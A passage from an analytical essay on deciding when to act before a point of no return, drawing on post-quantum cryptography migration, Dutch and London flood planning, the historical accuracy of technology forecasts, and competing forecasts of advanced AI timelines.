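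His rule compares three periods. *X* is how long the data must stay secret, *Y* is how long replacing the old encryption will take, and *Z* is how long until the machine exists. If *X* + *Y* > *Z*, the organisation is already late. *X* matters because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later ("harvest now, decrypt later"). The organisation keeps sending messages under the old encryption until the replacement is finished, so the last of them goes out after *Y* years and must stay secret for another *X*.

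For a secret with a lifetime of *X* years, the point of no return comes *X* years before the machine, and the latest start date is *Z* − *X* − *Y* years from now. Suppose a health service has records that must stay private for ten years, needs five years to change its systems, and expects the machine in twelve. It should have started three years ago. If it starts now, an adversary who records everything will be able to read messages from the last three years of the changeover while they are still sensitive. Nothing can now protect messages already recorded that must stay secret for more than another twelve years.

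For most signatures, by contrast, *X* is close to zero, because recording a signature today does not help a forger who has no quantum computer. But *Y* can be longer than for key exchange. Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that MITRE, an American research organisation, found products for quantum-resistant key exchange already shipping while those for signatures lagged. A single deadline for "going quantum-safe" would hide both differences.

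Mosca's rule treats *Z* as a single number, but he also gave odds. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, a page by a maker of encryption hardware, quotes his April 2015 estimate of a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key cryptography by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. These figures imply a hazard of about 1.4 per cent a year up to 2026 and about 11 per cent a year for the next five years. A constant hazard with the same median would have put the chance by 2026 at nearly 40 per cent, so Mosca evidently expected the risk to stay low at first and then rise quickly.

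No quantum computer has yet broken the public-key encryption in use today. On Mosca's odds, the chance that one will by 2031 is now 42 per cent. An organisation that starts a five-year replacement of its encryption at the end of 2026 would run that risk of a break before it finished, even if none of its data had to stay secret for a day. Mosca gave those odds more than eleven years ago, and both the machines and the methods of attack have changed since.

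### The estimates and the official dates in late 2026

*Z* depends on how large a machine the attack needs and how fast the machines grow. Researchers measure the size in physical qubits, the error-prone hardware units of a quantum computer. Many physical qubits have to work together as one reliable "logical" qubit. The table gives estimates for two widely used kinds of encryption, RSA-2048 and 256-bit elliptic curves.

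| Published | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | About 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid |
| Early 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Ten connections per qubit, not in a flat layout |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Flat grid |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits |

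The first row comes from the survey in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), which also cites a design that would run Shor's algorithm on as few as 10,000 single-atom qubits. The last row comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which uses a type of superconducting qubit designed to suppress one kind of error. Its figure varies considerably with its assumptions. Changing one raises it to about 45,000 qubits, and finishing in an hour and a quarter would take about 611,000.

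The rows assume different machines, so they don't show that the task has become almost nine hundred times easier since 2019. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the Google-led work behind the March figure, warns that a small machine with very demanding specifications may be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. The clearest drop on comparable hardware came in May 2025, when Craig Gidney of Google cut the 20 million estimate by a factor of twenty. That is still a large reduction in six years, and it didn't require anyone to build anything.

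Existing machines are far smaller than the estimates require. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reported that the largest had roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits in June, and that demonstrations had reached at most about a hundred logical qubits. It also noted that the estimates for elliptic curves had fallen through better algorithms alone, so an official who watched only the hardware would have missed much of the change in *Z*.

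The Google-led team tried to limit the damage by withholding its circuits. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof that lets others verify the circuits' stated properties without seeing the circuits. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an independent team openly published a construction with comparable resource requirements in June, three months later. Withholding the design probably did not delay others by much.

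Governments have set earlier deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography. The United States had planned to finish by 2035. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to protect key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. Canada, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom have milestones between 2028 and 2030, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare are aiming for 2029. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) counts milestones in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier ones.

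Even the new American deadline could leave some messages exposed. Microsoft has warned that a code-breaking machine could appear within about five years, or by about late 2031. If it did, a message that a federal agency sent under the old encryption in December 2030 would stay secret for less than a year. An earlier deadline would protect more messages, but NIST, the US standards institute, already thinks agencies have "little margin" to meet this one, so its guidance puts especially sensitive or long-lived data first.

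The replacement may not be permanent either. In the week of 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the method does not break either standard in practice, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. The US National Security Agency (NSA) responded by urging a faster changeover. British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

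Moving quickly to the new standards still makes sense, even though they have just lost some credibility, because the old encryption is much more certain to be vulnerable to a quantum computer. NIST also allows agencies to run old and new encryption together on sensitive systems, though this takes more computing power. The NSA also stressed making cryptography easy to replace. An organisation that knows where all its cryptography is, and can swap it without rebuilding everything, will have a smaller *Y* next time. That matters because, as the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out, people can remove malware or patch a bug once they find it, but a broken cryptographic foundation takes years to replace.

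### Signposts and triggers

Some planners work without a reliable date. They choose a measure, called a signpost, that should change as the point of no return approaches, and agree in advance what they will do when it reaches a certain level, called a trigger. Dutch water managers have developed this approach furthest, because they have to build for a sea level that nobody can forecast well.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) begins with how long each available measure will keep working. A measure reaches its tipping point when it no longer meets the objective, for example when a lake can't store enough fresh water to keep shortages down to one year in ten. Planners estimate that date under several scenarios. A rough estimate is enough, such as fifty years on average, with forty at the earliest and sixty at the latest. They then draw the measures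 as lines on a kind of metro map, with stations where they can switch from one measure to another. Any route that reaches the end of the century without a gap is a workable plan.

The trial case was the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies water to much of the Netherlands during droughts. Existing policy looked adequate for about thirty years, and small improvements would add about ten. Raising the lake by up to 1.5 metres might be necessary, but not before about 2080. In the meantime, the government only had to keep that option open, mainly through planning rules for building near the water. Newer model runs then suggested that existing policy would last about fifty years instead of thirty. If the government had started raising the lake based on the first estimate, it would have spent the money two decades early.

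The trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the lead time. Suppose a sea wall is adequate until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, and a new wall takes twenty years to build. The trigger should then be set at 40 centimetres. If the rise later speeds up to two centimetres a year, the remaining 20 centimetres take only ten years, and the wall is ten years late. A trigger at 20 centimetres would allow for the faster rise, but if the rise didn't speed up, the wall would be ready twenty years before it was needed. Planners have to choose which of these mistakes to risk, even if they can measure the sea level more accurately.

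Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, propose matching the response to the strength of the signal. A weak signal is enough to justify studies and preparation, while construction requires a strong one. They suggest calling a trend strong if natural variation alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time, and weak if the figure is up to 25 per cent. Since the studies are part of the lead time, starting them on a weak signal leaves less to do when a strong one appears.

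The choice of signpost also matters. Flood damage persuades politicians, but big floods are too rare for their frequency to be a good guide to a trend. Sea level is less dramatic but gives an earlier signal. For fresh water, Haasnoot and colleagues simulated many possible weather records for a climate that warms by 4°C by 2100. In half of them, a statistical test detected a trend in rainfall shortage between about 2025 and 2035, while a trend in average summer river flow took about ten years longer to detect. A planner who relied on river flow would therefore have about ten years less to act, even with a correct forecast.

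### When the signal comes too late

London's flood plan shows how a careful system of this kind can run short of time. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, has protected the city from storm surges since the 1980s. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), officials track ten indicators of change, including sea level, to judge when to raise walls and when to replace the barrier.

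The 2012 plan called for a decision on the barrier's future by 2050. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved that deadline to 2040, while the upgraded or new barrier must still be working by 2070. The deadline moved because officials had raised their estimate of the time needed between decision and operation from twenty years to thirty, to leave room for planning and approval before construction. They also raised the planning time for defences downstream from five years to between ten and fifteen.

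The estimated date for replacing the barrier changed in August 2026. Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. With a thirty-year lead time, the latest start date falls between 2020 and 2030. If the decision were made in 2040, the new barrier would be ten to twenty years late. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke had already criticised the "wait-and-see attitude" in *Before the flood*, an article reposted by e-mc2.gr, pointing out that the first barrier was completed 31 years after the flood of 1953.

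London still has some time. The Environment Agency will reassess the options by 2030 and could decide then. Higher walls upstream would let the gates stay open more often, which would make the barrier last longer and postpone the point of no return. A government can therefore sometimes change this point, as well as the starting date and the lead time. London can do so because the barrier wears out gradually and its operators can use it less.

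Fast exponential growth gives much less warning than a rising sea. If a quantity doubles every year and the lead time is six years, the trigger has to be set at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, when the quantity may look negligible or be hard to measure. Only a year is left once it reaches half the dangerous level, which most people would find alarming.

The quantum case has a similar problem. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* proposes a smaller code-breaking task as an intermediate benchmark, which would need about 6,700 cat qubits, compared with 22,593 for RSA-2048. If the number of usable qubits doubled every year, a machine that could break RSA-2048 would arrive about 21 months after the benchmark was reached. American agencies have four and a half years from the executive order to the first of its deadlines, and NIST considers that tight, so an agency that waited for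 the benchmark would start years too late. It might not even hear that the benchmark had been reached, since an intelligence service that could read its rivals' messages would have good reason to keep quiet. A mathematical discovery could also break a code without any growth in hardware to warn of it.

Haasnoot and colleagues accept that waiting for a signal is sometimes too risky, particularly when the lead time is long and the consequences of being late are large. A government then has to decide based on the forecast alone. To check in advance whether it is in that position, it can add up the time it would need to detect a change, confirm it, reach a decision and carry it out. If the total is longer than the interval between the first usable signal and the point of no return, a government that waits for the signal will finish too late, though monitoring can still help it adjust its plans.

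## How well can anyone date a technology that does not yet exist?

A government that can't wait for a signal has to rely on a forecast, so it needs to know how often forecasts of new technology come true. Few people have gone back to check, but Richard Albright did so for *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?") and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45 per cent qualified, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

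Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that about 80 per cent of the 1967 forecasts in computing and communications were right, against less than half in other fields. The forecasts that judges rated highest included business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives rated lowest. Albright attributed the difference to sustained trends, in which falling costs let more people experiment, which kept the trends going. This is only limited encouragement for anyone forecasting AI, because a reader in 1967 would have needed to know in advance which fields would have such trends.

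Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, and Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected about that share to come true. In a fairly hard general-knowledge quiz, untrained people are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer.

Carie Mullins ran a much larger check of technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense in 2012. Mullins's team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and found enough evidence to judge 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Short-range forecasts did better than longer ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess by a statistically significant margin.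 But the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

A related study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding a standard number of years would not correct them. The comparison of early and late forecasts can include only events that eventually happened, because the others have no date to compare.

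### A one-in-three record

The best numbers on forecasts of ten years or more come from a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It covers 435 forecasts from 16 documents, on subjects from population to space technology. A forecast succeeded if its error was no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 forecasts succeeded, or 35 per cent.

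| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

The ranking is less reliable than it looks. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Its predictions included a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Half of the successful forecasts based on numerical trends came from one NASA report. Without that report, the success rate for trend forecasts falls to about 37 per cent, slightly below that of models.

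The overall rate is more useful because it helps us judge how precise a forecast ought to be. The ministry might have set its deadline using a bell-curve forecast with a median of ten years, which puts about two-thirds of the probability within three years of the median. Mullins allowed the same range for a ten-year forecast, and only 16 of 47 such forecasts (34 per cent) fell within it. The constant-hazard forecast puts 21 per cent of its probability in that range. A forecaster who draws the bell curve therefore claims about twice the precision that the record supports, even though the record includes some fairly easy questions about population.

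Mullins found no difference in success between forecasts of ten years and those of more than twenty. But the margin for counting a forecast as correct grows with the forecast period, so a thirty-year forecast has an eighteen-year window. Equal success therefore means that errors in years grow roughly in proportion to the forecast period.

### What long-range forecasts can be scored on

We can score a forecast if it names an event, a date and a measure that people will still be collecting on that date. In 1980, forecasters predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. In 1964, others predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but we can't check that prediction without deciding how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives both examples. A researcher at a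 large charitable funder wrote the review to learn how far to trust such predictions, and found that past exercises could teach him little.

Even a precise forecast may be hard to check decades later. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the sources Mullins's team found covered only those aged 15 and over. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia, which had since broken up. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which are needed to judge their record, since being right half the time shows good calibration at 50 per cent confidence but overconfidence at 90. There is also usually no baseline, such as a poll from the same year or a simple extension of the trend, to show how hard the question was. Muehlhauser found the "random guesses" in the Mullins and Fye studies unconvincing as a substitute, so the finding that most methods beat them is weak evidence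 that those methods work.

Forecasts of a technology without precedent are also hard to score because it arrives only once. If a forecaster gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and it does, that single result hardly shows whether 25 per cent was a good estimate. It is more practical to score the same forecaster or method on many smaller predictions that come due earlier. Work on AI provides many such predictions, as well as tests of each of the main methods for estimating a date.

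### Extending a trend

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) points out that extending a trend works only while the forces behind it stay much the same. According to New Space Economy, American energy forecasters between 1950 and 1980 often failed to allow for shocks such as the 1970s oil embargoes, after which people used energy more efficiently.

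Nobody knows what point on a trend corresponds to the arrival of a new kind of technology. Many early predictions held that human-level AI would appear once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, objected that this follows only if building AI takes no new ideas, and that the people making the argument often failed to address that assumption.

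The trend that AI forecasters now watch most closely comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. In March 2025, the longest horizon of any model was about an hour. In November, METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

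At that pace, the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about one working year, in the autumn of 2028. Even if that growth rate is quite wrong and the horizon doubles every 5.5 months instead, it will get there only a year later. The bigger uncertainty is what an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon could do. METR's 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, and a model that can finish half of such tasks might still be bad at running a hospital or persuading a hostile committee. So even if the trend continues exactly as predicted, we can't use it alone to date the technology that people are worried about.

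### Asking experts

RAND developed the Delphi method to improve on panels in which one forceful person could sway the rest. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Their answers usually converge after several rounds. The 1964 study that did so badly in Mullins's table used this method. Experts can agree without knowing enough to be right, and the push for consensus can hide the view of a dissenter who knows something.

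Armstrong and Sotala argued that we should expect experts to be bad at predicting when AI will arrive. Research on expertise finds that people become good judges when they repeat a task and quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody has had that experience with the arrival of human-level AI. The difficulty also depends on whether the remaining work is "grind", which takes a lot of effort and money, or "insight", which takes new ideas. Project managers can estimate grind tolerably well, but insight is harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala thought the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, probably wasn't close to being solved because it had been open for so long. They said mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved, because insight is so hard to foresee.

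Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 95 published predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, reducing each to a single date. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Just over a third of the predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, far enough away that the predictor could not be proved wrong for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI at about the end of their own lives. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the predictor's expected death.

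The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. Armstrong and Sotala, who agreed it was an error, had apparently read the column as recording whether the person was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the people correctly, 54 per cent of predictions from researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent from other AI researchers. The figure for everyone together was 36 per cent, so predictions in that range were common but most fell outside it.

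Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, all because they were too early. Human-level AI had not arrived, so no prediction could yet have proved too late. Any record compiled before a technology arrives has this bias, which makes forecasters look too eager whether or not they are.

More recent forecasts of AI have mostly erred the other way. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record on short-range questions. Of its 172 questions, 38 have now resolved. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

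| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed on all four, so the failures aren't independent. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, sixty times the actual figure. A policymaker therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that forecasters are always too cautious about technology or always too optimistic.

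Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed nothing would change. Their accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how large they thought the risks to humanity were by 2100. So a good short-range record does not yet help much in deciding whose long-range warning to believe.

### Comparing past cases

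Another approach is to find a group of similar cases, called a reference class, and see how often or how quickly things happened in them. The National Research Council describes a careful version, in which experts list past situations that resemble the new one and rate how similar each one is, and an administrator then applies a rule fixed in advance. This stops people from choosing whichever analogy suits them after seeing the answer.

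Forecasters still have to choose which class of past predictions to use. In Albright's results, about 80 per cent of the computing and communications innovations predicted in 1967 had arrived by 2000, compared with about 45 per cent of all hundred innovations. Human-level AI belongs to both groups, and it could also be classed with human hibernation as an attempt to copy biology.

Armstrong and Sotala suggested testing arguments of this kind by imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some respect the argument ignores, and asking whether its conclusion would still hold. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, held up better than the economist Robin Hanson's argument that another technological revolution is due. Moore's law seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's argument relies on the timing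 of earlier revolutions, so it depends on the date of the industrial revolution being more or less inevitable, which many historians would not accept.

### Modelling the steps

A forecaster can also break the route into stages and estimate each one. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, does this for a milestone called the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group estimates how fast METR's time horizons are growing and judges how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

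This makes the assumptions visible, which is an advantage over a bare date. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 and explained why. METR had improved its measurements and newly tested models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo lowered the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate, but nobody can check the judgement behind that cut until an Automated Coder exists.

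Breaking a problem into steps can also hide the steps that nobody thought of. If a model has five stages and leaves out a sixth, its date will be too early even if all five estimates are excellent. The date can be too late if the model includes an obstacle that somebody finds a way around.

### Definitions and speed

Forecast dates for advanced AI differ by decades, partly because people are dating different things. In the November 2026 post *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every AI Futures Project author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. In June, by contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* had reported medians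 of about 2050. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), falls between these forecasts.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
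| Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | AI matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030–2040, possibly earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

The definitions explain little of the gap. The AI Futures Project requires AI better than the top experts, a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile, yet its date is about twenty years earlier. The institute's milestone is stricter in one way: it covers every occupation, so a single one that AI could not master would delay it, while "virtually all" allows exceptions. But for this to explain the gap, AI would have to take two more decades to master the last few occupations after outperforming the best people at nearly everything else.

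Some of the gap comes from when the forecasts were made and what they assume. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before most of the year's evidence was available. Its medians also assume that the milestone arrives this century, so a panellist who sees a one in five chance that it won't would give a later date without that assumption. The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, which makes its date earlier. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs that kind of forecast, because it wants to know what will happen if it doesn't.

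Survey wording can also shift the answers. In an earlier round, the institute asked its panel which of three scenarios for 2030 would best match reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the "slow progress" scenario described something close to AGI. Panelists who expected much less progress than that could only choose "slow".

The remaining disagreement is mostly about speed, and asking forecasters the same question can help to locate its source. The institute has already asked its panel to forecast METR's time horizons in the near term. If the panel and the AI Futures Project gave similar answers for the end of 2027 but still differed by twenty years on the final milestone, they would agree on how fast time horizons will grow in the near term but not on how much the benchmark leaves out. Better data on software tasks would not settle that disagreement,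 but evidence from ordinary occupations might.

### What a moving date shows

In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, in a speech that Negele and colleagues quote. It is hard to tell whether this shift of more than two decades was a response to evidence or to fashion, and events in 2026 have not settled the question because "approach human reasoning" is so vague.

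A forecaster can keep moving a predicted date later in good faith. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster assumes a constant hazard with a median of ten years. If the technology hasn't arrived by 2031, the median is still ten years away, so it has moved from 2036 to 2041. Readers can check such a forecaster by tracking the probability of arrival by a fixed date. The chance of arrival by 2036 should fall from 50 per cent in 2026 to 29 per cent in 2031 if the technology still hasn't arrived. A forecaster who still gives 50 per cent in 2031 has changed the underlying forecast and should explain why.

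A forecaster who expects to be more confident next year should generally be more confident already. The possible rises and falls in their probability for a fixed date should therefore balance, once each is weighted by its size and likelihood. If someone's revisions can be predicted from their earlier ones, new evidence isn't causing them.

Noise, by contrast, shows up as too much movement in a forecast. If a forecaster responds properly to evidence, the squared changes in a probability, added up until the answer is known, should average *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. From a start of 50 per cent, that is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50 to 80 per cent and back, twice, has already reached 0.36 (four changes of 0.3, squared) and is still at 50 per cent. One such history could be bad luck, since 0.25 is only an average, but if it happens on question after question, the forecaster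 is overreacting.

It takes longer to notice that a forecast date keeps receding. Suppose someone keeps predicting a technology with a ten-year median and a constant hazard, and after thirty years it hasn't arrived. The chance of waiting that long was 12.5 per cent under that forecast, but would have been 59 per cent with a forty-year median. Anyone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely should now put 83 per cent on the slower one, and so give a median much more than ten years away. A forecaster who has kept saying ten years, without new evidence to offset the long wait, is not learning from it.

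The data behind the old joke that AI is always twenty years away come mostly from different people predicting in different decades, so they don't provide a test of this kind. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's correction, considers the similarity of old and new predictions only weak evidence that the newer ones ignore developments in between.

A better case is Kokotajlo's group, whose scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI taking over coding in 2027. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. A scenario isn't a median, but the date had clearly moved later. His median then moved to mid-2028 in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it a little earlier again. In November the group named 2027 for a more demanding milestone. From January to November the remaining time shrank from nearly four years to little more than one,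 so the date does not always recede.

Noise is harder to rule out, because the group changed direction within a year and either evidence or overreaction could explain that. Its published reasons count in its favour, and several rest on METR's measurements. But the required horizon was a judgement, and the November revision relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

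Suppose one forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives 5 per cent. If it happens, the odds shift by a factor of ten towards the forecaster. If it doesn't, and nobody has imposed a slowdown, they shift by a factor of less than two towards the sceptic. One miss would therefore be a poor reason to dismiss the group, but repeated misses, each followed by a new date a year or two away, would be a good reason.

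### Forecasting the politics

Knowing exactly when a technology will arrive is not enough to set a deadline for stopping it. The point of no return also depends on how soon rivals copy the technology and how quickly voters and companies come to rely on it. The latest date by which a government must start depends on how long it takes to act. Engineers have no special knowledge of these things, and almost nobody has a record of scored forecasts about them.

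The closest evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to forecast politics and economics one to twenty-five years ahead. A typical question was whether a country's majority party would still hold its majority after the next two elections. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Most of the forecasts he could score looked three to five years ahead, and accuracy fell towards chance over that range, although Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than people often suggest. Muehlhauser's colleagues nevertheless assume that nobody can predict an election two cycles away better than by guessing.

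None of Muehlhauser's examples is about when people will lose the ability to change an outcome, and a forecast of that date would be very hard to score. Nobody can see what would have happened without action if a government acts and the harm never comes, or whether acting in the last year before the harm would still have worked if the government does nothing and the harm comes. Unlike an arrival date, which eventually turns out right or wrong, a point of no return can therefore remain in dispute long after it has passed.

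Officials could test parts of a forecast of when a technology can no longer be stopped. They could record their estimates of how many companies will be able to build a system by a given year, or how long a law will take to come into force, and compare them with the results. The lead time for their own work should be the easiest to estimate, but officials get that wrong too, as London's planners did with the Thames Barrier after operating it for about forty years.

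## When does a mere possibility deserve serious attention?

Many warnings about future technology come with no probability that anyone could check. Someone says that a thing could happen and immediately adds what must be done about it. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher and historian of science, objected to that step in discussions of the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He noticed sentences that began with an "if" and a merely possible development, then treated that development as inevitable by ending with a consequence that demanded attention now.

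In one of his examples, Nordmann accepted that if people could ever conquer ageing, it would be legitimate to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objected to a shortened version of the argument, in which anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant time is already complicit in murder. This version turns a question about an existing treatment into a duty to support research that may never succeed. Nordmann did not directly attribute it to anyone, but he quoted the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey as seeing no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

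Many sensible warnings have the same grammar. Nordmann did not object to the warning that, if global warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. People who heard it asked whether the warming was real, whether it would continue and what might slow it down, and did not start working on the ethics of life under water. Their questions concern the present and the past, so evidence can help answer them.

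Such questions are easiest to skip when a trend seems to answer them. The draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces recorded that paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits four years later, or about five letters a minute. At "a similar rate of progress", patients might communicate at nearly the speed of speech by 2020. But that phrase doesn't determine a date, because adding the same number of bits each year gives only about 22 letters a minute by 2020, while multiplying by twenty every four years passes the speed of speech (roughly 900 letters a minute) by about 2013. Nordmann's deeper objection was that no increase in spelling speed amounts to a machine that reads thoughts.

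Nordmann called people who reason this way credulous, because they assume that engineers can build whatever the laws of nature permit. He also accused them of wasting ethical concern, which he considered scarce, and of asking questions that have no intelligible answer. Nobody can say, for instance, whether humanity would be better off if more people resembled Gandhi, because there is no standpoint from which to judge. People today would find it even harder to judge beings whose minds and values a technology has remade.

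Unintelligibility is a weak objection to most warnings of a fait accompli. People can know that they object to being killed, or to living under a system they can't switch off, without imagining being a different kind of creature. The objection is stronger at the soft point of no return, where people have come to like their dependence, because it is unclear whether their contentment or our alarm should count.

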